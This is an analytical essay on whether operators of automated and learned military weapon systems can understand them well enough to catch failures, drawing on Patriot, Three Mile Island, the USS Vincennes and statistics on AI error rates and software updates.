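# Whether operators can understand opaque military AI well enough to catch its failures

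## What a crew must understand to supervise an automated weapon

Many modern weapons do part of their work automatically. Air defence systems detect and classify objects and can launch interceptors at them. Targeting aids search images and other data and flag people, vehicles or buildings as possible targets. Armed forces generally put a crew in charge of such systems and expect it to step in when the system is wrong. Whether the crew can do so depends on how well it understands the system, and software that has learned from data is harder to understand than software that follows rules written by programmers.

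When a radar picks up an object, the software opens a track, which is a record of the object's position, course and assigned type. A label such as "aircraft" or "ballistic missile" appears on a screen. The crew then has minutes, sometimes only seconds, to accept the label, check it against other information, or stop what the system is about to do. Crews of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of army air defence systems, describes how crews control the system. Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so a crew that hesitates allows the launch. In either mode, the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

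### Supervisory control

Hawley treats control as a continuum that runs from manual operation to full autonomy. His definitions come down to who does what:

| Form of control | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Little or nothing by itself | Perform most or all of the task |
| In-the-loop | Supports the operators | Keep selected key functions and make all or most decisions |
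| Supervisory (also called on-the-loop) | Runs all operations automatically | Set goals, monitor, and intervene when needed |
| Autonomy | Runs all operations automatically | Give no guidance and have no means of intervening |

Patriot's semi-automatic mode belongs in the second row and its automatic mode in the third. Changing modes takes a single switch, but it changes the operator's job considerably. Under supervisory control, the operator receives status information through a machine, typically a computer, and acts only to keep performance within the desired limits. The crew therefore judges the system largely by the system's own displays. If the software misidentifies an object, the screen shows the wrong identification exactly as it would show a correct one.

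Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, say the purpose of this kind of monitoring is to detect, diagnose and compensate for system failures. According to Hawley, operators often need a deep knowledge of the system, including how its control algorithms dictate its actions, before they can intervene appropriately. He considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they must stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens while keeping up a broad picture of the situation so they can judge when to act. Yet he does not propose a return to manual control, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who tried to handle each engagement themselves.

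The philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) make a similar point about the phrase "on the loop" in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. A person on the loop may still be unable to intervene because events move too fast, some steps are out of view, or the person does not understand the system well enough.

### What a mental model is for

An operator's working idea of how a system behaves is called a mental model. Rouse and Morris define mental models by what people can do with them: describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict what it will do next. They tied the definition to purposes because defining a mental model as whatever an operator knows leads to the trivial finding that people must know something to perform their tasks. They conceded that their own definition does not fully avoid this problem,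 but it does name the kinds of knowledge to look for. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer whose work they draw on, gave a narrower list for supervisors: predicting events, finding the causes of observed events, and choosing actions that will change the outcome.

Such definitions focus on how a system works. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues started with one and widened it after a field study with eight operators of petrochemical plant control panels. The new version also covered how the system fails and what workarounds exist, according to ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*.

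For a weapon crew, a mental model can deliver three different things, and a crew may have one without the others.

Prediction is knowing what the system will output next. An operator who has watched many tracks may be able to predict that the system will label the next fast, steeply falling object a "ballistic missile". Even if he predicts every label correctly, he may not know whether an object is a missile.

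Knowledge of reliability means knowing where the system tends to go wrong. A system's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. An operator who knows roughly where that boundary lies might know, for example, that labels are less reliable when another radar is transmitting nearby. A commander can use this knowledge to restrict when the system operates, and a crew can use it to decide when to check the system's labels more closely. Hawley describes this knowledge when he writes that crews must learn through experience when they can trust a system and when it needs extra scrutiny. But a crew can know that labels are less reliable under current conditions without knowing whether a particular label is wrong.

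Diagnosis means working out, during an event, that the system is wrong and in what way. The crew needs to know the type of fault because different faults call for different actions. If the track corresponds to no object, there is nothing to shoot at. If the object is real but has the wrong label, the crew must identify it by other means before anyone fires. If the label is correct but the system is in a mode the crew has forgotten about, an order meant as preparation can set off a launch.

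Stopping the system whenever something looks odd may be enough where a delay does little harm. An analyst going through a list of possible targets, for example, can set a doubtful one aside. But in missile defence, a crew that halts a correct engagement lets a missile through. Stopping at every doubt replaces one kind of error with another, and a crew can avoid both only if it can tell a false alarm from a real one. Armed forces should therefore judge anything they give crews, whether a longer course or software that presents reasons with each label, by whether it helps them make that diagnosis. Crews may come to trust a system more, or score better with it on average, and still be unable to diagnose a failure when it happens.

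### How wrong models survive

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that operators of complex systems often misread them during a failure. This is partly due to the operators' mental models, which Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, call "buggy" when they are inaccurate or incomplete. An operator with a buggy model struggles to answer three questions: "what is it doing? why did it do that? what will it do next?" The book's material comes mostly from airline cockpits and operating theatres, so it applies to weapon crews by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, since pilots and anaesthetists also supervise automatic equipment and have little time when it surprises them.

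People form buggy mental models of devices in ordinary ways. They carry over their ideas about an older device to a new one that looks similar. Displays can hide an important change of state, or make two unrelated events appear linked. Users fill the gaps in what a device shows them with guesses, and when the device looks simple, they have no sign that anything is missing. Woods and colleagues argue that when people lack a sound model of a device, the cause is more likely to be a design that shows too little of what the device is doing than a fault in the user.

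Such models last partly because people can work around what they do not understand by keeping to a few familiar methods, and partly because the situations that would expose the error seldom come up. Poor feedback also helps them persist. If two crews each accept a hundred correct labels, one after sound checks and the other out of habit, both see a hundred successes, and the second crew has no reason to revise its ideas. The result is what psychologists call poor calibration, in which people are confident about things they have wrong. Pilots made remarks such as "I never knew that I did not know this" when researchers debriefed them after a simulated flight.

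A crew can also have correct knowledge and fail to use it. Woods and colleagues call knowledge "inert" when a person can recite it afterwards, or in a classroom, but does not call it to mind when the situation requires it. The cues may differ from those in training, or events may move too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening. Passing a written exam on how a weapon works is therefore weak evidence that a crew could diagnose a fault in it.

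People also make errors by simplifying. They sort continuous quantities into a few classes and treat connected things as separate. A one-word label on a console encourages this because it doesn't show whether the radar evidence behind it is strong or weak. Woods and colleagues still regard shortcuts as necessary, because full reasoning would often take longer than the work allows. For them, the important question is whether people know a shortcut's limits and can stop using it in time.

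### Programmed, learned and opaque systems

How good an operator's mental model can become depends partly on how the software was made. In a programmed system, people wrote the rules. A hypothetical rule might apply the label "ballistic missile" to any object that moves faster than 1,000 metres per second and is falling from above 20 kilometres. An operator who knows the rule can predict the label. If the label appears unexpectedly, the operator also knows that the speed and altitude readings must both have met their thresholds, and that at least one of them may be false. The rule may still be a poor one. Hawley describes Patriot's engagement algorithms as "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. But a crew that knows a brittle rule can at least work out which situations will make it fail.

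A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. To build an image classifier that distinguishes rocket launchers from ordinary lorries in aerial photographs, for example, developers gather thousands of pictures in which people have labelled the vehicles. A training program then adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the classifier's outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Nobody writes down what a launcher looks like. The weights may respond to the launch tubes, or to the forest tracks where launchers happened to be standing in the training pictures. If the classifier labels a lorry as a launcher, an operator can look at the photograph and disagree, but cannot consult a rule to find out which part of the picture produced the label.

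A system is opaque when its users cannot trace how its inputs led to its outputs. Building on work by Jenna Burrell, Wood and Rebera call a system opaque in practice when people could understand it but a particular user cannot. The user may lack the training. Even an expert may face too many weights and connections to examine, or may find that developers have retrained the system before a review is complete. A system is opaque in principle when nobody, including its developers, is in a position to understand it, for instance because no one can say what its internal layers represent. Wood and Rebera hold that systems built with older, rule-based methods are generally transparent, as are some small learned models, but that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

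"In principle" is a strong phrase for that last group, because one reason given is that the underlying mathematics may not be known yet, and that could change. The distinction makes no immediate difference to a crew on duty, since a programmed system is just as opaque as a learned one to operators who have never seen its rules. It matters when someone tries to fix the problem. An instructor can teach a crew the rules of a programmed system, but if no one knows why a classifier confuses lorries with launchers, the instructor can only describe the mistakes that testers have already seen.

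An operator can sometimes catch an opaque system's error without understanding its cause. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff using an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A staff member reviews the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. She does not need to know why the system erred because the video lets her judge for herself. If the same software were used in a weapon that selects and attacks targets beyond the range of its operator's radio link, nobody could stop the mistake. An air defence crew falls between these cases because it can intervene, but often has no video, only a track that the system itself produced.

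Wood and Rebera also argue that trained judgement, good character and intuition can make up for much of what users cannot see inside a system, as long as users know a minimum about how it works. This argument is persuasive for the person with the video but weaker for a crew whose only evidence is the system's output. The minimum that such a crew needs to know may be most of what a good mental model contains.

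Automation bias is following an automated recommendation without adequate checking. Hawley calls much the same habit "automation misuse". It is a separate failing from poor understanding, because a crew may understand its system well and still not check it. A crew that understands its system poorly may miss a wrong answer even when it checks carefully.

### What US policy requires of operators

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on such weapons, requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", gives transparent feedback on the system's status, and provides clear procedures for turning functions on and off. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, the directive also requires training and doctrine that help operators and commanders understand the capabilities and limitations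 of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions. It also calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. Scharre (2023), who helped to shape Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, pointed out in an annotated copy that this last requirement was new wording, and linked it to the poor transparency of deep learning, the method behind most large learned systems. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

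The 2023 requirements support some of the three uses of a mental model better than others. Training on limitations should help a crew know when its system is unreliable. The interface rules cover status and switches, but a crew could know which mode its system is in and how to turn it off without being able to tell a false track from a real one. The "relevant personnel" who can explain the technology might be engineers far from the console. The Department of Defense also exempts some operator-supervised systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. These include systems that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against saturation attacks or attacks that leave little time to respond. Supervisors also have the least time to work out what has gone wrong during such attacks.

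## Perrow's theory of why operators misread complex systems

Charles Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. He wrote a paper on the organisational side of the accident for the presidential commission that investigated it. The commission blamed the plant's operators more than anyone. Perrow disagreed because he thought nobody in the control room could have known at the time what was wrong. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999), he extended the argument to chemical works, ships, aircraft and military warning systems.

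### How operators come to misread a system

Perrow begins by observing that any part of a system can fail, including its design, its procedures and the people who run it. Designers expect this and add backups and alarms, which handle most single failures. But designers cannot plan for every way two or three small failures might affect one another. Perrow calls this tendency of parts to interact "interactive complexity" and describes it as "a characteristic of a system, not a part or an operator".

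Physical closeness alone can cause such an interaction. The tanker Dauntless Colocotronis scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to lie where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and from there into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew had felt only a slight jar. Perhaps not realising that oil was burning, they sprayed the fire with water, which spread it.

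Operators usually cannot see such interactions, so they rely on gauges and lights, many of them indirect. A light may indicate the position of a switch, for example, when the operator needs to know the position of a valve.

They still have to act, so they settle on some account of events. Perrow thinks they do this almost without effort, before any deliberate decision, and that what they then do may be perfectly rational if the account is right. According to *Book Review*, a commentary on Perrow written for an Ohio University course, operators then compare the results of their first actions with what their account led them to expect. If the two agree, they tend to forget that the account was only a guess. As Perrow puts it, "sometimes, we must believe before we can see", and later readings that contradict the account seem mysterious when they should count as signs that the guess was wrong.

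A mistaken account of what is happening may do little harm if operators have time to abandon it, but in a tightly coupled system they do not. Perrow calls a system tightly coupled when "processes happen very fast and can't be turned off", when staff cannot isolate a failed part, or when there is no other safe way to keep production going. Such systems allow few delays or substitutions, and designers must build in almost any aid to recovery beforehand. The disturbance spreads while operators work on the wrong problem, and their actions may make it worse.

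Perrow calls the result a normal accident because, "given the system characteristics, multiple and unexpected interactions of failures are inevitable", not because such accidents are frequent. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) applied the theory to weapons that select their own targets and concluded that better design, testing and training can reduce the risk of such accidents but never remove it.

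Perrow's critics mostly dispute his claim that accidents in complex systems are inevitable. Even if he is wrong about that, he could still be right that operators will misread such a system during a failure, which matters more for a weapon crew.

### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water in a sealed, high-pressure circuit, which passed the heat to a second circuit that drove the turbine. The first circuit had a tank called the pressuriser, which normally held half water and half steam. The steam cushioned the circuit against surges, and a relief valve at the top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

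On 28 March 1979 the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped, probably because a small leak had set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance staff had left the valves on their pipes closed two days before. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have alerted the operators, who took eight minutes to find out. With the heat unable to escape, pressure rose in the first circuit, the relief valve opened as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after a shutdown, so the core still needed water. Once the pressure had fallen enough, the control system signalled the relief valve to close, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. All these failures occurred within the first 13 seconds, according to *Book Review*.

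A light on the control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but the *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) explained that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators could also have checked readings from the valve's drain pipe, but Perrow noted in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that those readings were unreliable because the valve had been leaking for weeks.

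The water level reading was even more misleading. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so the operators judged it partly from the level in the pressuriser. As the pressure fell, water around the core boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The pressuriser's gauge correctly showed a rising level while the core was losing water.

By then, emergency pumps were forcing cold water into the circuit, a process called high-pressure injection. The operators had learned to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, because without the cushion of steam a surge can break pipes. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, shared this fear. The operators saw that the water level in the pressuriser was climbing towards the top and that a valve seemed to be closed. If there was too much water in the circuit, the right response was to add less,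 so they cut the injection to about half.

The low pressure in the reactor did not fit this account. The operators had just opened the feedwater valves quickly, and thought the sudden cooling might have made the water shrink. A supervisor told investigators that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about". When a sharp pressure spike later set off a safeguard system, an operator attributed it to a faulty instrument. Perrow argued that this was not unreasonable, because some instruments were faulty and so many alarms were sounding that the operators had switched some off.

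The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and by the end of the accident over half the core had melted. In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article, Perrow credits the diagnosis to someone who arrived about two hours into the accident and had not spent that time acting on the wrong explanation. According to the National Academies, closing another valve, the block valve, stopped the loss of water, and the level in the core began to rise slowly. The operators could have closed the block valve at any time if they had known why they needed to.

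Better training might have helped. The commission found that the operators had never been trained specifically in the dangers of water reaching boiling point in the core, although the plant's owner believed the water had done so in an incident a year before. Perrow doubted that training could go far enough. Operators practised for accidents that designers had foreseen, usually with one main cause, whereas the possible combinations of failures are almost limitless. Operators also have to recognise when a rule applies. Babcock & Wilcox's training department said it taught them not to cut the injection when a reactor was losing coolant, but the crew at Three Mile Island did not know that their reactor was losing coolant. After the accident the company issued new instructions to keep injecting. These proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the rule was changed back to something close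 to the old one.

A different crew had already recovered from nearly the same situation. Mike Derivan was shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977 when the reactor lost feedwater and a relief valve stayed open, as he recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. His crew also cut the injection, but they found the open valve before the core was damaged, helped by the reactor running at only about nine per cent of its capacity. The cooler core gave them more time, which supports Perrow on coupling. Their recovery also shows that operators can abandon a mistaken explanation during an event.

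Independent evidence can make up for a lack of time. At NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, a faulty 46-cent chip altered a routine test message so that it reported incoming missiles. Much like the operators at Three Mile Island, the staff knew what their equipment was supposed to send but had no display of what it was actually sending. They still recognised the alarm as false, on one occasion in under three minutes, because their satellites and radars, which did not depend on the chip, showed no missiles. Perrow, who recounts the episode, classes military early warning as both complex and tightly coupled.

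### Central control or local discretion

Perrow's theory implies that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs central control and local discretion at the same time. When one failure quickly causes the next, only people at the top can see the state of the whole system, and everyone else has to carry out orders at once. But the operators closest to the equipment are the most likely to understand failures that interact in unexpected ways, and they need the freedom to depart from the manual. Perrow had no solution, and wrote that those who worked on the problem "could not find a way to have both". He found that managers of risky systems tended to choose central control and neglect what operators knew.

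An air defence crew would face this conflict if headquarters, with a wider view of the airspace, ordered it to fire on a track the crew doubted. Requiring the crew to obey would waste its knowledge, but letting it use its own judgment could delay a correct order until it was too late.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers thought some organisations had solved the problem. They studied aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and other dangerous operations with good safety records, and called them high reliability organisations. Their staff look out for small failures and resist simple explanations. During a crisis, experienced people on the front line take over decisions. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

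That example does not apply well to missile defence, where stopping is not always the safe choice. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that an aborted landing almost always leaves the aircraft safe, so the sailor does not need to know what is happening elsewhere. They also object that researchers chose these organisations for their good safety records, so the studies cannot show that the organisations' practices caused those records. The organisations understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly. The researchers also watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather.

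In his reply, Perrow relied on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces. Sagan compared the two theories case by case and found high reliability theory inadequate, because groups within the forces had put their own interests ahead of safety and often failed to learn from accidents. But near misses do not settle the dispute because, as Leveson and colleagues observe, readers can take Sagan's cases as proof of either luck or good defences.

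### Are the categories too vague to test?

Leveson and colleagues accept that complex systems are harder for operators to manage in a crisis, but they reject Perrow's sorting of whole industries by complexity and coupling. He puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous class, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely. Mining, which he rates as fairly loosely coupled, has always been dangerous. They add that two plants in the same industry can differ greatly in design, and that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough to measure.

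The accident rates are weaker evidence against Perrow's theory than they appear, because the theory concerns accidents that arise from interacting failures, and he attributes most mining deaths to other causes. But if investigators decide only afterwards whether an accident arose from interacting failures, almost no accident record could count against the theory. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly from how often they had accidents. He said a proper test would need new systems and more rigorous concepts.

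The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, rests on ill-defined concepts and offers little help with policy. Perrow partly agrees that the category is small. He says the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were all avoidable and do not fit the theory.

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), Hopkins argues that even Perrow's main example does not fit his theory. He attributes the accident to management failures, especially failures to pass on information. Warnings from before the accident give this view some support. After the Davis-Besse incident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues about operators who cut the injection too soon. The warning stalled in the customer services division, and the company sent it to the plants only after Three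 Mile Island. An engineer at another utility had described the same sequence in a report that reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the regulator before the accident.

Perrow had answered this criticism in 1981. He argued that the company's decision to give the warning a low priority looked like a mistake only in hindsight. Power companies were sending the regulator some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and no operator could remember them all. Even an operator who remembered the right one would have had to recognise that it applied. This argument defends the operators well, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the accident was inevitable, because the company's engineers knew how crews could misread the plant, and a light connected to the valve itself would have removed one source of the confusion.

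The two sides' remedies overlap despite their dispute. Perrow, looking back on his book in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, recommended building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. Leveson and colleagues also recommend separating parts, along with removing hazards and unnecessary complexity. Such designs leave a crew with fewer interactions to misread and more time to correct a mistake.

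### Accidents that begin in software development

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks both camps start their analysis too late, once a system is in service. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, and contractors then design, build and test the product in sequence. Operators give their views only near the end, when changes are expensive, so confusing displays stay in the product, some weaknesses remain hidden, and known faults go unrepaired. Ding applies the theory to several accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

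Ding's clearest example is from 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew of the error and had written a fix but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. He argues that such an accident is not "normal" in Perrow's sense, since people understood the cause and had a remedy.

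Ding's argument explains how a misleading display reaches a crew. It explains less about why the crew settles on a particular wrong account, so it is compatible with Perrow's description of misreading. The evidence for it is also limited. Ding says the waterfall method was typical of military software, so it presumably also produced many systems that never had a serious accident. Only one of his four cases offers a contrast, and it concerns software that the US Air Force developed in repeated short cycles and used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

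### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks and classifies aircraft, supplied correct altitude data showing that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The decision to fire came only about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar.

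Congressional and Navy investigators blamed "scenario fulfilment", in which the crew expected an attack and unconsciously read the evidence to match. This is very close to Perrow's account of misreading. Ding recounts that later analysts put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Aegis showed the plane's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change themselves. They may also have mistaken the plane's shrinking distance for its altitude.

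A stranger possibility is that Aegis automatically replaced the airliner's track number, 4474, with one that another ship had entered, and then gave 4474 to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone on the Vincennes who then asked about 4474 would have received the naval aircraft's data, which correctly showed it descending.

The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the crew saw what it expected, a second person checking the altitude might have caught the mistake. If the numbers had changed, a second check would have produced the same wrong answer, and only a warning about the change or a separate source of information could have helped.

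| Theory | Explanation of the false report | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | A rare change of track numbers misled a crew that had no time to discover it | Designers could have foreseen the change and added an alert |
| High reliability organisations | The crew had little experience of using Aegis under stress, and one officer reportedly stuck notes on his screen | An experienced crew might also have struggled with the displays |
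| Software development (Ding) | Users had little say in the design, and the display did not indicate climb or descent | A poor display alone does not explain why the crew expected an attack |

Ding has good evidence that the display was a known problem. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, recalls arguing with his boss in the 1970s for an indicator of climb and descent. A General Accounting Office report found that Aegis tests were unrealistic because crews could guess roughly where and when a mock attack would come. The report came out three weeks after the shootdown, but its interviews ended in March 1988, so the shootdown cannot have influenced what the interviewees said. This evidence doesn't show which mistake the crew made.

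### How often operators misread systems

Cases like these show in detail how trained crews sometimes misread complex systems, but not how often, because investigators study the systems that had accidents. Perrow criticized official inquiries for blaming whatever conditions they find and never examining plants that had the same conditions without an accident. His own book has the same weakness. Davis-Besse is a useful exception because it was a near miss that an engineer followed up.

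Successful diagnoses also leave fewer traces than failed ones. Perrow noted that an operator who prevents an accident by breaking a rule may never come to anyone's attention. If breaking the rule causes an accident, an inquiry examines what the operator did.

Counting accidents per mission does not solve this problem. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq after flying past them and mistaking them for Russian ones. Scott Snook, who studied the case at the US military academy at West Point, found that the units involved had gradually drifted away from written procedures in small, practical ways. Perrow notes that there was one such disaster in over 1,000 sorties, but nobody knows how often pilots misidentified an aircraft and noticed in time, or how often they met an unexpected friendly aircraft at all.

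Near-miss reports come somewhat closer to measuring how often operators misread a system. American aviation's confidential reporting system received more than 4,000 a year when Perrow described it. But reporting is voluntary, and a crew that never realises it has misread its instruments won't report the error. To measure the rate, a researcher has to know that a fault is present and record what every crew does about it, including the crews that catch it. This is straightforward in a simulator, because the researcher introduces the fault.

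## What a crew can reason from when a system has learned its rules

The operators at Three Mile Island misread their reactor, but they knew roughly how a reactor works. They understood what a relief valve does and why the core needs water, and that knowledge was enough to diagnose the problem once somebody applied it. A crew supervising a learned system may have no comparable knowledge, because nobody wrote down how the system turns inputs into outputs. The crew has to build its mental model from whatever written rules exist, its experience of past cases, and any reasons the system displays with its output.

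Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, apply Perrow's theory to AI. They class deep networks as complex because nobody can directly interpret how a network will treat a new input. They considered the AI models of the time loosely coupled, since few systems fed one model's output into another. But a weapon crew's whole system is tightly coupled whatever software it runs, because the missile is on the launcher and the crew has only a few seconds to act.

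Perrow's account of misreading should also hold for such a crew, which will still settle on an explanation and act on it. Perrow's operators were looking for something that had broken. A classifier can label an airliner as a missile even when every part of the system works as built, so the crew instead has to notice that the object differs from the training examples in some way that affects the classifier. That is much harder to show on a gauge than the position of a valve.

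### Written rules

A crew that knows a program's rules can reason about cases it has never seen. For example, the crew can work out that a crippled aircraft in a dive might satisfy a rule meant for ballistic missiles, even if no crew has ever reported such a case.

Programs with separate steps also let people check intermediate results. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of early translation software, which tagged the parts of speech, looked up the words, and then built the correct endings. A check at each step could catch an error before it spread. Modern translation software does everything in a single network without these checkpoints, and targeting aids could lose them too. A hypothetical older program might measure a vehicle's length before comparing it with a catalogue of launchers, and an operator who saw a length of 40 metres would know that something had gone wrong. A network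 that goes straight from the pixels to the word "launcher" has no measured length to display.

Few weapons will be one large network, however. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, expect near-term military AI to consist of narrow components inside larger systems, such as a classifier that spots targets or software that merges data from several sensors. A crew can then check a learned component's output against what it knows about the programmed parts. If the radar measures a speed of 200 metres per second, the label "ballistic missile" is suspicious however the classifier arrived at it. The crew loses this check if the speed reading also comes from a learned component.

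A sceptic could object that crews never had the rules. Large programmed systems such as Patriot contain far more code than any operator could read, so they are already opaque in practice, and a crew would lose nothing if a learned system replaced one.

The objection is largely right about the seconds in which a crew must decide, but weaker about what armed forces can do afterwards. Engineers can trace a programmed system's mistake to a rule and warn every crew about other objects that would trigger it. This advantage of written rules depends on somebody passing the warning on, which Babcock & Wilcox failed to do before Three Mile Island.

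### Experience of past cases

Without rules, a crew can still learn from watching. Suppose a classifier has labelled 300 objects, the crew later found out what each object was, and every label was right. If the classifier's true failure rate is p, the chance of n correct labels in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual way to set an upper limit on p is to find the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

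(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to doctors for complications they had not yet seen in a series of more than 30 patients. For the crew's 300 clean cases, the upper limit is 1 per cent. To lower it to one in a thousand, the crew would need 3,000 clean cases, which would take 300 days at ten confirmed labels a day.

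Even this calculation overstates how much evidence the crew has from experience. It assumes independent trials, but 300 labels given to the same few airliners on the same route amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials. It also assumes that somebody confirms each label, but an object that flies out of range may never be identified.

The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that researchers can apply the formula separately to subgroups, such as age groups, using each one's smaller n. If the crew saw only 30 of its 300 objects during heavy radar jamming, the upper limit for jamming is about 10 per cent. If it saw none, it can't set a limit for jamming. Crews have the least experience of rare conditions, and a learned system is also most likely to have had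 too few training examples of them.

Conditions in war may differ from anything in the training data. This is called distribution shift, and an enemy can cause it on purpose. Browne and Bailey give the examples of a target recogniser that works in clear weather but fails in fog, and one that learned mostly from desert scenes and struggles in jungle. They add that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable, repeatable ways, whereas an AI system's failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate.

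In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a squad of Marines tried to get past a system the agency had built to identify human beings. The Marines worked out how to do it in a day, according to Hauptman's *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023). Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The camera detected none of the eight, as PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) reports. However many walking people the camera had detected before, that record was no evidence that it would detect people somersaulting.

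### What an update does to experience

A software update can make a crew's experience out of date overnight, even if it improves the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. If they are a tenth of all patients and every error falls on them, the new version is wrong about one elderly patient in five, but the doctor has no reason to stop trusting its predictions for them.

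Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with online workers, who judged whether 150 objects were defective with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer computed, which neither gained nor lost them money. They could earn money only by learning which objects the adviser got wrong. Halfway through, the researchers raised the adviser's accuracy to 85 per cent. Workers did better when the update only removed errors. When it also introduced new ones, they did worse than they would have done with the old adviser, because they had to relearn which objects it got wrong.

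New errors of this kind are common unless developers try to prevent them. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and checked whether the new versions still got right the cases that the old ones had. Every retrained model was better overall, but the share of these cases it still got right ranged from 76 per cent down to 40 per cent, with the lowest figure for a model that predicted deaths in hospital. A routine update would probably change the training data less than this retraining did. Developers can also penalise new errors during retraining, and in these tests they could often avoid some of them with little loss of accuracy. The crew would still not know about the new errors that remained.

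The January 2026 strategy of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, requires AI vendors to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. The strategy calls this "a primary procurement criterion", according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the department's reason, which is that it cannot work with models that are "months or years old". The requirement does not set how often a weapon's software must change. But if a crew did receive a new model every 30 days and confirmed ten labels a day, it would see at most 300 cases from each version. Even if it found no failures, those cases alone could not bring the upper limit on that version's failure rate below 1 per cent.

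### Failures on cases that look easy

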